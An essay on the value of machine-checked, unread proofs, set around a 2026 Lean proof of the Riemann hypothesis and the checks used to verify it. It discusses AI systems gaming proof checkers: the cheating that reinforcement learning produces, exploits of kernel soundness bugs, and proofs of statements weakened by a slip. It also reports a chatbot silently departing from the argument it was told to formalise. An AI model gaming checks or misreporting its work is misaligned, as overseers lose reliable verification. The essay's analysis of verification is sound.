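# Whether proofs written for machines have value, and whether self-improving AI needs mathematics that people can read

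## Formal proofs and who reads them

A formal proof is a mathematical proof written in full in a logical language, so that a computer program can check every step. Mathematicians have worked slowly on such proofs for more than half a century, mostly to confirm results they had already proved in ordinary prose. AI systems now write them too, faster than people can read them. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread, which he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) gives its length as about 17 million lines of code. Proofs like this raise the question of what use there is in an unread proof, one that a computer has accepted but no person has followed. They also bear on whether AI systems that improve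 themselves need mathematics at all and, if they do, whether people have to be able to understand it.

### What the computer checks

Nearly all proofs in journals and textbooks are informal, written in ordinary mathematical prose for human readers. In *Formal Proof* (2008), the mathematician Thomas Hales described how their writers skip routine steps, assume a great deal of background and often appeal to intuition or a picture, trusting that a trained colleague could fill the gaps. Harrison (2008) defines a formal proof, which leaves no such gaps, as one written in a precise artificial language with a fixed set of permitted steps, so that checking it is purely mechanical.

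Even 1 + 1 = 2 takes some work at this level. Hales defines 1 as the successor of 0, and 2 as the successor of 1. Two rules define addition: *m* + 0 = *m*, and *m* + S(*n*) = S(*m* + *n*), where S means "successor of". The proof is then 1 + 1 = 1 + S(0) = S(1 + 0) = S(1) = 2.

For anything harder, the expansion quickly becomes unmanageable. Hales cites a calculation that writing out the number 1 in the set theory designed by Bourbaki, a group of French mathematicians, would take more than 4 trillion primitive symbols. Bourbaki never meant anyone to prove real theorems that way. People who want formal proofs use a proof assistant, software for writing and checking them. Lean matters most in the present debate; HOL Light, Isabelle and Coq are older alternatives. A proof assistant comes with a library of results that its users have already proved, and a new proof can cite any of them instead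 of starting from the axioms. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, is a large project to formalise much of mathematics, and human reviewers oversee it.

Proof assistants are large programs and have bugs, so their designers leave the decision to accept or reject a proof to one small component, the kernel. The rest can be as elaborate as users like, and includes tactics, which are short commands that generate stretches of proof automatically. A bug in a tactic may waste the user's time, but it should not let a false theorem through, because the kernel still has to check whatever the tactic produces. HOL Light's kernel is a few hundred lines long and implements ten rules of inference and three axioms. *What is the kernel?* points out that Lean's kernel is small enough for outside programmers to write their own version and check Lean's proofs independently.

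### A one-line example

Take two propositions, *p* and *q*, and the theorem that if "*p* and *q*" is true then so is "*q* and *p*". An informal proof might run: suppose both hold; then *q* holds and *p* holds, which is what we wanted. Most mathematicians would not bother to write even that. In Lean the theorem and its proof fit on one line, where the symbol ∧ means "and":

`theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.right, h.left⟩`

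Everything before `:=` is the statement, the formal sentence that the proof establishes. Here the statement is that, for two propositions `p` and `q`, a proof `h` of `p ∧ q` gives a proof of `q ∧ p`. The part after `:=` is the proof, which pairs the right half of `h` with the left half, in that order.

The kernel never receives this abbreviated version. Other parts of Lean first expand it into something close to the following:

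`fun (p q : Prop) (h : And p q) => And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)`

Lean's textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, explains at length that Lean treats every proposition as a type, like the types of whole numbers or text strings in programming. The objects of that type are the proofs of the proposition. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an expression has the right type, which compilers do routinely. Here `h` has type `p ∧ q`, so `And.right h` has type `q` and `And.left h` has type `p`. The rule `And.intro` combines proofs of two propositions into a proof of their conjunction, here `q ∧ p`. The whole expression is therefore a function from proofs of `p ∧ q` to proofs of `q ∧ p`, as the statement requires, and the kernel accepts it. If the two halves were swapped, the result would have type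 `p ∧ q`, and Lean would reject the line.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes through the same kind of procedure. There is just vastly more of it.

### Three readers

A checking program tests only whether a proof is complete. Length, helpful names and a sensible order of exposition don't affect the result. Lean's reference manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and the kernel checks only the proof's validity.

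Unlike the checker, an AI system that builds on a theorem can often use the statement and ignore the proof. Lean's design encourages this because the kernel treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. According to the textbook, once a proof is complete, users typically need to know only that it exists. But an AI system may also read a proof to judge whether the code is fit for a library or to borrow a technique. This already happens in Tau Ceti, a project that extends Mathlib. According to Lean's website, people set the project's direction through roadmaps, AI contributors write and review the code, and the kernel checks the proofs.

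Then there is the person who wants to know why the theorem holds. Here the omissions that make a proof informal turn out to be a service, since they clear away the routine and leave the ideas in view. A proof is human-legible if a trained person can follow it and say why it holds, in a feasible amount of time. Formal proofs can fail this test even when they are short. The mathematician Akshay Venkatesh, in *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, traces the problem to a paper of 1965 by John Robinson, who observed that logicians had always kept each step of a deduction simple enough for a person to grasp at once, and that computers made this restriction unnecessary. Venkatesh gives an example of what followed. A group is a basic structure of algebra, a set with an operation that behaves in some respects like multiplication, and its usual definition lists several axioms. William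 McCune used a theorem-proving program to show that a single equation is enough:

x · (y · (((z · z⁻¹) · (u · y)⁻¹) · x))⁻¹ = u

The program's proof has about thirty lines. Venkatesh prints the opening lines and invites the reader to work out how each leads to the next, which is close to hopeless. Breaking the steps into smaller ones that a person could follow makes the proof unmanageably long.

McCune's proof is correct, but hardly anyone could claim to understand it. Mathematicians can also use a result without understanding its proof, and they did so long before AI. Hales mentions a 1,728-page work by Frederick Almgren on the higher-dimensional analogues of soap films. Its main theorem is fundamental to the field, yet Hales thought he would be lucky to work through the proof in a year, and wondered whether the reputations of the author and editors were reason enough to cite it. *The Purpose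 of Proofs* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, asks whether a Lean-verified proof that P ≠ NP, the central conjecture about the limits of efficient computation, would satisfy a reader who could not understand it.

A proof can also be wrong even though people understand it and find it useful. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. It took readers ten years to find the mistake. The correct proof, which came almost a century after Kempe's, still uses his idea.

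### Two earlier proofs by computer

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed a correct proof of the four-colour theorem, the first famous proof to depend on a computer. Georges Gonthier's *Formal Proof* presents their strategy as a repair of Kempe's argument. It is enough to consider maps in which exactly three borders meet at every corner. Euler's formula implies that the regions of such a map have 6 − 12/F sides on average, where F is the number of regions, so at least one region has five sides or fewer. If it has two, three or four sides, one can erase part of its border, colour the smaller map that results, and then show that a colour remains for the removed region. For a five-sided region, Kempe tried to free a colour by swapping two colours along one chain of regions and then two along another. His proof fails because the first swap can spoil the second chain. Appel and Haken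 instead looked for larger clusters of regions on which Kempe's method does work, with enough variety that every map must contain at least one of them.

The original proof used a computer to test nearly two thousand clusters. A simpler proof, found in the 1990s by Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, needs only 633, but the largest still involve about 20 million cases each. The team reported that mathematicians had never fully accepted the original proof. Nobody could verify the computer's part by hand, and as far as the team knew, nobody had independently checked all of the part meant for human readers. Gonthier added that running the code again proves little, because a programming mistake will produce the same wrong answer every time.

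Gonthier's remedy was a formal proof in Coq, finished in 2005. He had begun by verifying only part of the program from the 1990s, but then noticed that he had no guarantee that he had correctly stated what the program was supposed to do. He therefore formalised the whole theorem, text and computation together. Making every step explicit also led him to a new, more symmetrical way of describing maps. A formal proof need not be obscure, at least when a person writes it and is looking for the reasons.

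The Kepler conjecture states that no packing of equal balls is denser than the pyramid used to stack cannonballs, which fills π/√18 of the available space, or about 74%. Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998, which eventually consisted of 300 pages of text and three computer programs. According to *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales 2024), twelve referees worked on it for years until they were exhausted and quit. The journal published the full proof in 2006, although the referees had not completely certified it. By then Hales had started a project to have a proof assistant check the proof instead of referees. He and a large international team finished in 2014, after an estimated 20 work-years, with about half a million lines of proof code. A laptop can check the main part in about five hours, but one set of inequalities takes about 5,000 hours of processor time.

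But the outline of the proof is short. Dividing space into cells reduces the question to a single ball and its near neighbours. A network of points and lines represents the arrangement of those neighbours, and a computer lists every network that a counterexample could have. For each network, the distances between the balls would have to satisfy a system of inequalities. The computer shows that none of these systems has a solution, so there is no counterexample and the conjecture is true.

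Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, report that the team corrected hundreds of small errors along the way. They note that they verified a reworked proof, so the result does not show that the original was error-free. Nor did verifying the proof make it generally useful. Hales admits that the team proved most of its lemmas in the narrowest form that would serve, and that the material would need more organising before others could readily build on it.

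Alexander Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, arranges proofs on a staircase by how much of each people have followed. He places the four-colour and Kepler proofs on steps where the machine does a great deal of the work but one person can still explain to another why the theorem is true. Higher steps hold proofs that nobody has read, and then proofs that nobody could read. This seems right about the strategy of the two proofs but somewhat generous about their details, given the doubts over the hand-checked part of the 1976 four-colour proof and the inability of Hales's referees to check all of his Kepler proof. In both cases, people had an account of how the proof worked before any proof assistant verified it. Hales could write in 2008 that each formal proof began as a traditional one, but with AI systems the formal proof can come first, and the explanation later or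 not at all.

### What self-improvement might require

Self-improvement here means that an AI system changes its own code or training, or builds a new system, so that the result performs better. The changed or new system that takes over is called its successor. Whether this process needs mathematics that people can read is three separate questions, which may have different answers.

One question is whether an AI system can improve itself without mathematics that people can read. If it can find good changes by trying them out, or by using theorems that no person has read, then its progress does not require human understanding, though that understanding may be valuable for other reasons.

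Whether self-improvement can be safe without mathematics that people can read is a separate question, because a more capable successor may also be more dangerous. Suppose a system proves, before handing over control, that its successor will never take some harmful action. The proof's validity doesn't depend on whether anyone has read it. If it is valid, the protection depends on whether the proved statement describes the harm people care about and whether the proof's assumptions hold for the real system.

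Oversight requires someone to decide whether a change goes ahead, and to be able to notice trouble and stop it. A successor could in principle be safe even if its overseers had no good grounds for believing so. How much they must understand is an open question. They may need to understand the proof itself, or only the statement and its assumptions, or no mathematics at all if tests and monitoring give them enough information.

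## How a proof that nobody has read is checked

Anyone who relies on an unread proof relies on the programs that checked it. In November 2026, mathematicians had to decide publicly how far they were willing to trust such programs in the case of the Riemann hypothesis.

The Riemann zeta function ζ(*s*) is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for every complex number *s* with real part greater than 1, and a standard construction extends it to every *s* except 1. The Riemann hypothesis states that every *s* with ζ(*s*) = 0 has real part ½, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on.

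Alpöge released his proof on 20 November as Lean code, with a short announcement and no paper. The code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 source files, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, a website that maps them. Two of the files contain everything the proof claims. One defines four propositions, and the other proves them, along with Mathlib's own version of the Riemann hypothesis, using theorems from the remaining 175,185 files. The four propositions include the same hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, which are related to ζ and help number theorists study the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

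A day later the people who develop Lean and Mathlib published a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), in which they expressed full confidence in the proof. They took their four criteria from *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post that had appeared nine days earlier on the mathematics blog Xena:

1. The formal statement matches the theorem that mathematicians have in mind.
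2. The code compiles.
3. The code proves that statement and not some other one.
4. The proof is valid.

Specialists had already vetted Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis, and the communities relied on it for the first criterion. The other three criteria took a day of computing.

### From compiling to independent checkers

How much checking a proof needs depends partly on where it comes from. Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, whose code is meant to mislead the user or exploit a bug. It treats unreviewed AI-written proofs as malicious, and for malicious proofs it recommends the strictest in a series of checks, each of which catches errors the previous one misses.

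The first step is to compile the proof, which includes checking it with Lean's kernel. This exposes incomplete arguments and faulty tactics, but not every gap, because Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a proof and fill it in later. Lean still displays tick marks for success on a theorem whose own proof is complete, even if that proof cites a result that relies on `sorry`.

Compiling a proof this large is also a practical problem. The Xena post describes an attempt to compile the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic had produced in September. The first try quickly ran out of memory, and the job needed a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which Anthropic lent. The code also stayed in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because Lean files can run arbitrary programs while they compile, including ones that delete files. Sutherland (2026), at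 MIT, recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules of Alpöge's proof compiled without errors on the day of the release. Dozens of other people soon reported the same result.

Lean can then list the axioms on which a theorem depends, directly or through the results it cites. Any leftover `sorry` or assumption added by the author appears in this list as an axiom. Sutherland and Rubinstein each found only Lean's three standard axioms. One makes two propositions equal if each implies the other, another allows the choice of an element from any non-empty type, and the third makes related objects equal once they are grouped into classes. Rubinstein also scanned all the source files for anything that could bring in an unproved assumption. But the list of axioms relies on Lean's own records, and a program that runs during compilation might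 add a theorem to those records without sending it to the kernel.

In a replay, a separate tool reads the stored theorems and proofs from the compiled files and runs each one through the kernel again. Sutherland's and Rubinstein's replays both accepted all 175,187 modules. According to Lean's manual, a replay still assumes that the compiled files are well formed. It also uses the same kernel as the original check, so a kernel bug would produce the same wrong verdict twice. Nor does it protect against an author who has changed what the theorem means.

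Such a change is possible because Lean lets users add notation and alter how it interprets a line of text, so a line that reads `RiemannHypothesis` could stand for something trivial. Members of the Lean community therefore wrote a separate file that contains the statement, imports only Mathlib and has `sorry` in place of the proof. A tool called Comparator built the submitted proof inside a sandbox and then, outside it, compared the theorem proved with the one in the trusted file. The two matched, and a second comparison tool, part of a checker called con-leche, gave the same result. Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files in his build were identical, byte for byte, to the official ones. These checks rule out a substituted theorem, but both tools would still report a match if Mathlib's own definition were wrong.

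The remaining risk is an error in the kernel, and the best protection is to check the proof again with programs that have as little as possible in common with it. Lean can export a proof as a plain list of definitions and elementary proof steps. For the Riemann proof, the list fills about 62 gigabytes. Because it is only data, nothing hidden in the source files can run during the check. Sutherland checked the list with nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote independently in the programming language Rust, which accepted it after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Rubinstein's run of nanoda found no errors in 1,484,729 declarations, which are the definitions and theorems that the five main results depend on, together with auxiliary items that Lean generates.

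Some programs could not check the whole proof at first because of their own limits, but none of them reported a mistake in it. Lean4lean, a checker by the logician Mario Carneiro, reached its limit on the number of steps in five modules and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, that came with Lean could not process one of the proof's definitions. A newer con-leche accepted the whole export that evening in just over three minutes. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities could add con-ron to the list of programs that had accepted the proof.

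Independent checkers catch errors found only in Lean's official kernel, but they cannot catch an error that they all share or a flaw in Lean's logic.

### The regress argument

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton think that no amount of such checking is enough. In 1979, the two computer scientists argued with Alan Perlis that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which colleagues read it, criticise it and use it. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton apply this view to the 722 AI-written mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, many of them with Lean code. Their argument applies equally to the Riemann proof, though they were not writing about it.

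DeMillo and Lipton argue that a proof checker can't remove the need for trust, because it is itself a program written by fallible people. To trust its verdict, one has to trust its kernel, the compiler that turned the kernel's source code into a running program, and the operating system, and one could add the hardware. Verifying any of these layers requires other software, which must be trusted in turn. Reading a program's source code is not enough, because the tools that compile and run it could introduce faults that the source does not show, a point for which they cite Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. On their account, formal checking moves trust from the mathematical argument, which colleagues could examine, to layers of software that few mathematicians will ever inspect.

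They add that a single failure could do unlimited damage. In standard logic, any statement follows from a contradiction. If one false theorem entered a shared library, every later proof that used the library would be suspect.

DeMillo and Lipton are wrong to include the AI model among the things a mathematician has to trust, because the checker tests the finished proof regardless of the reasoning that led to it. They also cite OpenAI's withdrawal of several papers as evidence that the automated pipeline is fragile. But according to Xena, the three withdrawn papers had no Lean code, and the problem was a sign error, which is the kind of mistake formal checking is good at catching.

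The core of the argument still holds after these corrections, and milder critics share it. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes results that Lean has verified, but in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) he calls this "basically an appeal to authority", because he doesn't consider himself to know a result until he has studied it and convinced himself. Whether the checkers are a good authority is partly an empirical question, and some evidence emerged in the summer of 2026.

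### The soundness bugs of summer 2026

A soundness bug lets a checker accept a proof of something false. Carneiro notes in *Lean4Lean* that nobody reported one in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version of the software, during its release history. In 2026 people began using powerful AI models to look for soundness bugs in Lean 4, and found several within weeks. DeMillo and Lipton call this the "summer of Lean soundness bugs" and credit the phrase to Terence Tao, but the post they cite, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), is a guest post by Thomas Hales on Tao's blog.

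The first of these bugs did little harm. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July. Their release note, *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), explains that a hostile program could exploit the bug only while running in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had cruder ways to make Lean accept a bad proof, and the bug did not affect Comparator.

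Three days later a more serious case became public. The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by one when odd. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`. Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a plain contradiction, and the developers had a fix ready an hour after his report. They acknowledged in *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) that Comparator offered no protection this time.

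DeMillo and Lipton attribute nanoda's failure to blind spots it shared with the official kernel. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), instead reports that the official kernel left out a check on one complicated kind of definition, while nanoda performed that check but left out an unrelated one. The false proof exploited both omissions. Nanoda's bug had been fixed a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

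Adding checkers protects much better against error than against deceit. De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, since it took two distinct bugs to defeat it. This holds for honest mistakes, which are very unlikely to hit a gap in one checker and a different gap in another. But someone looking for gaps can combine them on purpose, as in the Collatz proof.

The complaint about shared blind spots fits a later bug better. In August the developers made further fixes, including one for a kernel flaw that let through a false proof, which nanoda also accepted. They believed that lean4lean did not have the flaw, according to the Lean Language Reference. However, de Moura reports that when Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI system specialised in security, nanoda caught every additional bug he found.

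Faults can also lie beneath the kernel, as the regress argument implies. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a tiny bogus proof with Lean's tick marks next to it. The security firm had found a flaw in a basic text-handling function of Lean's runtime, the support code that compiled Lean programs use. The kernel itself was sound in this respect. The flaw affected stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1, the version in which Alpöge's proof compiled, so a successful compile would have been weak evidence on its own. Nanoda, a Rust program, does not run on Lean's runtime.

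It is uncertain whether AI systems will exploit such gaps without anyone asking them to. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen it happen by December, and in *Riemann con leche* (2026) he describes the known cases as publicity stunts. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* records a bet on whether a flawed AI proof will pass Comparator and then survive 48 hours of expert scrutiny. Max, who has worked with formal methods for about eight years, is betting that one will. He argues that AI companies have strong financial reasons to train models on proofs that a computer can check, and that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat.

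### Checkers with soundness proofs of their own

Lean's developers responded partly with more checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena, a site that tests them, now has 36. But Breitner thought the real remedy was a checker that had itself been proved never to accept a false theorem. Carneiro had been working towards one for years with lean4lean. At the end of July, Breitner began looking for a quicker way to build one. His first attempt was a version of nanoda that justified each step in set theory as it ran, but the extra work made it too slow for practical use.

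Con-leche is justified once, in advance, by a proof that it is sound. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that Claude wrote the checker and its soundness proof under heavy supervision from Breitner. The proof interprets Lean's logic in set theory. Every type corresponds to a set, and every object of that type to a member of the set. A false proposition has no proofs, so it corresponds to the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of a false proposition, the empty set would have a member, which is impossible unless set theory contains a contradiction. The soundness proof rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz affair without slowing the checker, which can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

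A checker that uses a correct method can still give wrong results if its compiler or runtime has a fault. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs, to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. The Lean and Rust compilers would need matching faults to corrupt both checkers in the same way. This directly addresses Thompson's worry by making such a failure very unlikely, though still possible.

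The guarantee also depends on set theory. Lean's logic is a form of type theory. Hales recounts that type theory was one of two responses to the paradox Bertrand Russell found in 1901. The other was Ernst Zermelo's axioms for set theory, whose modern version, ZFC, is the usual foundation of mathematics. Logicians already knew that Lean's logic is free of contradiction exactly when ZFC, with the added assumption that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, is free of contradiction. Inaccessible cardinals are infinite sizes too large for the ordinary operations of set theory to reach from below.

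Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, prove a closer connection between Lean's logic and the extended version of ZFC. The two prove exactly the same formulas of second-order arithmetic, a formal language for talking about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. The Riemann hypothesis has equivalent forms in this language, so anyone who would accept a proof of it from those axioms of set theory has no reason to reject a Lean proof because of Lean's logic. Nobody can entirely remove the need to trust some axioms, because a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

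### The doubt that remains

One remaining worry is that the checking is partly circular. Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound, so a bug in that kernel might have let a faulty soundness proof through. This is unlikely to have led to a wrong Riemann proof being accepted, because con-leche would have to contain an error, Alpöge's proof would have to trigger it, and nanoda and lean4lean would also have to accept the same 17 million lines.

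Alpöge found and formalised the proof with Claude, Claude wrote con-leche and its soundness proof, and both Sutherland and Rubinstein used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run their checks. If Claude had a systematic fault or a tendency to deceive, that could in principle affect every stage. The best protection is that outsiders can repeat the work. Sutherland published the exported proof with a digital fingerprint that identifies the exact file, and dozens of people who compiled the source themselves produced the same export. Anyone with a fast machine and about 50 gigabytes of memory can run con-leche on the export in minutes. Repetition on different computers also makes a hardware fault an implausible explanation for the result.

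DeMillo and Lipton are right that some trust is always needed, but wrong that checking merely moves it elsewhere. In a single chain of software, one faulty part can let a false proof through. Several chains with different authors, languages and compilers are harder to get through, because the same false proof has to pass all of them. DeMillo and Lipton also fear a collapse, but they overlook how easy it is to check a formal library again. When the developers fix a kernel bug, they can rerun the old proofs and see which ones fail. A journal that discovered a careless referee would have no comparable way to recheck everything that person had approved.

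Having a person read the proof would not remove the remaining doubt. At one line per second, eight hours a day, reading Alpöge's code would take about 600 days, with no time to think. People are also less reliable at this work than the programs. Kempe's readers missed his mistake for years, and the referees of the Kepler proof never finished checking it. A reader who did finish would have relied on much the same axioms as Lean, so a contradiction in set theory would undermine the reading as well.

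A short explanation that experts could follow would be worth more, because it would support the theorem without relying on the same software. The proof is already getting shorter, and a version of about 76,000 lines passed the same kinds of check within a week. Even so, if something is wrong with a proof that has passed all these checks, the most likely problem is that its formal statement differs from what people meant, and someone reading the proof could miss that entirely.

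## Why a person still has to read the statement

A proof checker tests whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but the file does not record what the author meant by that statement. A flawless proof can therefore establish a statement other than the one the author intended. Running the proof through more kernels does not catch this error, because they all check the same statement.

### Two small mistakes

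Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Xena gives a faulty attempt to state it in Lean, equivalent to this one:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ¬ ∃ a b c n : ℕ, n > 2 ∧ a ^ n + b ^ n = c ^ n
```

Here ¬∃ means "there are no" and ℕ stands for the natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. If *a*, *b* and *c* are all 0 and *n* is 3, the equation becomes 0 + 0 = 0, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because compiling checks only that a statement is well formed. A team trying to formalise the known proof would soon find the mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. But an AI system told to prove or disprove it could "refute" Fermat's Last Theorem in a line or two, and every proof checker would correctly accept the refutation.

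A slip can also make a false conjecture provable. Suppose someone conjectures that a sequence of positive numbers that always decreases must get as close to 0 as one likes. This is wrong, because the sequence 2, 1½, 1⅓, 1¼, … always decreases but never falls below 1. In Lean the conjecture might read:

```
theorem shrinks (a : ℕ → ℝ) (pos : ∀ n, 0 < a n)
    (dec : ∀ n, a (n + 1) < a n) : ∀ ε > 0, ∃ n, a n < ε
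```

The part `a : ℕ → ℝ` makes `a` an infinite sequence of real numbers, ∀ means "for all", and ∃ means "there exists". Suppose the author types ℕ instead of ℝ, making the terms whole numbers. Each term is then at least 1 smaller than the one before. If the sequence starts at 50, it must reach 0 within 50 steps, which the assumption `pos` rules out. The two assumptions therefore contradict each other, and any conclusion follows from a contradiction. Lean will accept a proof of this theorem, which is true but applies to no sequence.

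People tend to notice when a mistake makes a statement too strong, because attempts to prove it fail. But a mistake that makes the statement too weak only makes it easier to prove, and an AI system that searches for any proof the checker will accept is likely to find such a mistake, whether or not it is trying to cheat.

### From two lines to ten thousand

When a library already has the right definitions, there may be very little to read. Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines of code. It relies on a function called `riemannZeta`, Mathlib's version of ζ. If this function is 0 at a complex number *s*, the statement requires *s* to have real part ½, unless *s* is 1 or has the form −2(*n* + 1) for some natural number *n*. That formula covers −2, −4, −6 and so on. A textbook might write −2*n* instead, but ℕ starts at 0. The exception for 1 is there because a Lean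 function needs a value everywhere, so Mathlib has to give ζ(1) a value, though mathematicians leave it undefined.

A reader also needs to know that `riemannZeta` is the right function, but can skip the code that constructs it. Mathlib contains proofs that the function equals the usual infinite sum whenever the real part of *s* is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By a standard theorem of complex analysis, only one function on the complex numbers other than 1 has both properties. The kernel has checked these proofs, so the reader can vet the definition by reading only the two short statements they prove.

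Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) describe a similar case in *On mass-produced math*. An OpenAI model proved that ζ has no zeros with real part above 7/8, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis but still a major result. They think there is little room to rig the formal statement, because it is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of ζ.

A person has much more to read when Mathlib lacks the concepts a statement uses. Xena mentions a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, the AI-written extension of Mathlib. About 5,600 of those lines contain the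 definitions that matter, including those of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptions that belong to no infinite family.

Xena reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully, and it considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable up to a point. If the code for one sporadic group defined something else by mistake, the real group would be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and so impossible to prove. But a proof only protects against omissions. If a faulty definition were so broad that it covered every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivial and could still be proved.

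### OpenAI's release of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all written by an internal AI model. Leech and colleagues report that the company claimed to have fully solved 63% of the problems and to have solved special cases of another 27%. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI mentions Lean versions of "many of the proofs", without giving a number, and promises more.

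Outside counts of the Lean code vary. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%. If they mean 42% of the problems, that is about 156, close to the 162 machine-verified papers that DeMillo and Lipton cite. A month later, a Xena post put the share of papers with some Lean code at 45%, but elsewhere counted 290 theorems with code. Partial formalisations and later additions probably explain the gap.

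The sign error behind the three withdrawals was found within a day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), it invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. By 10 October another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. The three withdrawn papers had no formal statements, so their withdrawal is not evidence about the quality of the formal statements in the release.

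Few people have compared the formal statements with the original problems. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the two matched. As of 12 November, according to Xena, still nobody had compared them systematically, though its author saw no reason to expect failures.

Xena did report a cruder mismatch. For about 38 of the 290 theorems (13%), the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem, and Xena's author suspects that OpenAI published before some formalisations were complete. The 13% therefore measures how often "comes with Lean code" would mislead someone about a paper's main result. It does not measure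 how often AI changes a statement's meaning when translating it, because the count would miss a dropped condition or a wrong type.

A much smaller audit examined the wording more closely. The operators of a website applied Xena's questions to the 26 Lean files behind their own pages. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports that six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. The kernels could not have found these errors because they don't check the text of the pages. One site's audit of itself can't establish how common such errors are in general.

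### When the paper and the code prove different things

Even if the main theorem in Lean matches the paper's, the Lean proof may not be the proof in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, demonstrate this with the true statement that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT-6 a wrong proof, which factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The chatbot instead used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without being asked, and the code compiled. Anyone who treated the code as a check on the written proof would have accepted a false factorisation.

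They found subtler differences between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 the company had announced a proof that solutions can "blow up", reaching infinite speeds in a finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of a solution up to order *m*, using derivatives of the input up to order *m* + 4. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs derivatives of the input up to order *m* + 5, because its proof sums a different series. This theorem is weaker, so it does not confirm the lemma as printed. Elsewhere the code proves a different bound from the one in the paper, by a different argument.

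Bastounis and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's written proof still needs ordinary peer review, though they do not claim that it is wrong and they accept that Lean code can show that a theorem is correct. That review matters most to people who want to learn from the paper or reuse its lemmas. Readers who need only the main theorem can rely on its formal statement once a person has checked it.

They also argue that no algorithm could translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary prose is harder than the halting problem, the task of predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. But this argument concerns the worst case over all possible texts, so it doesn't show how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong.

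### Left to Solve

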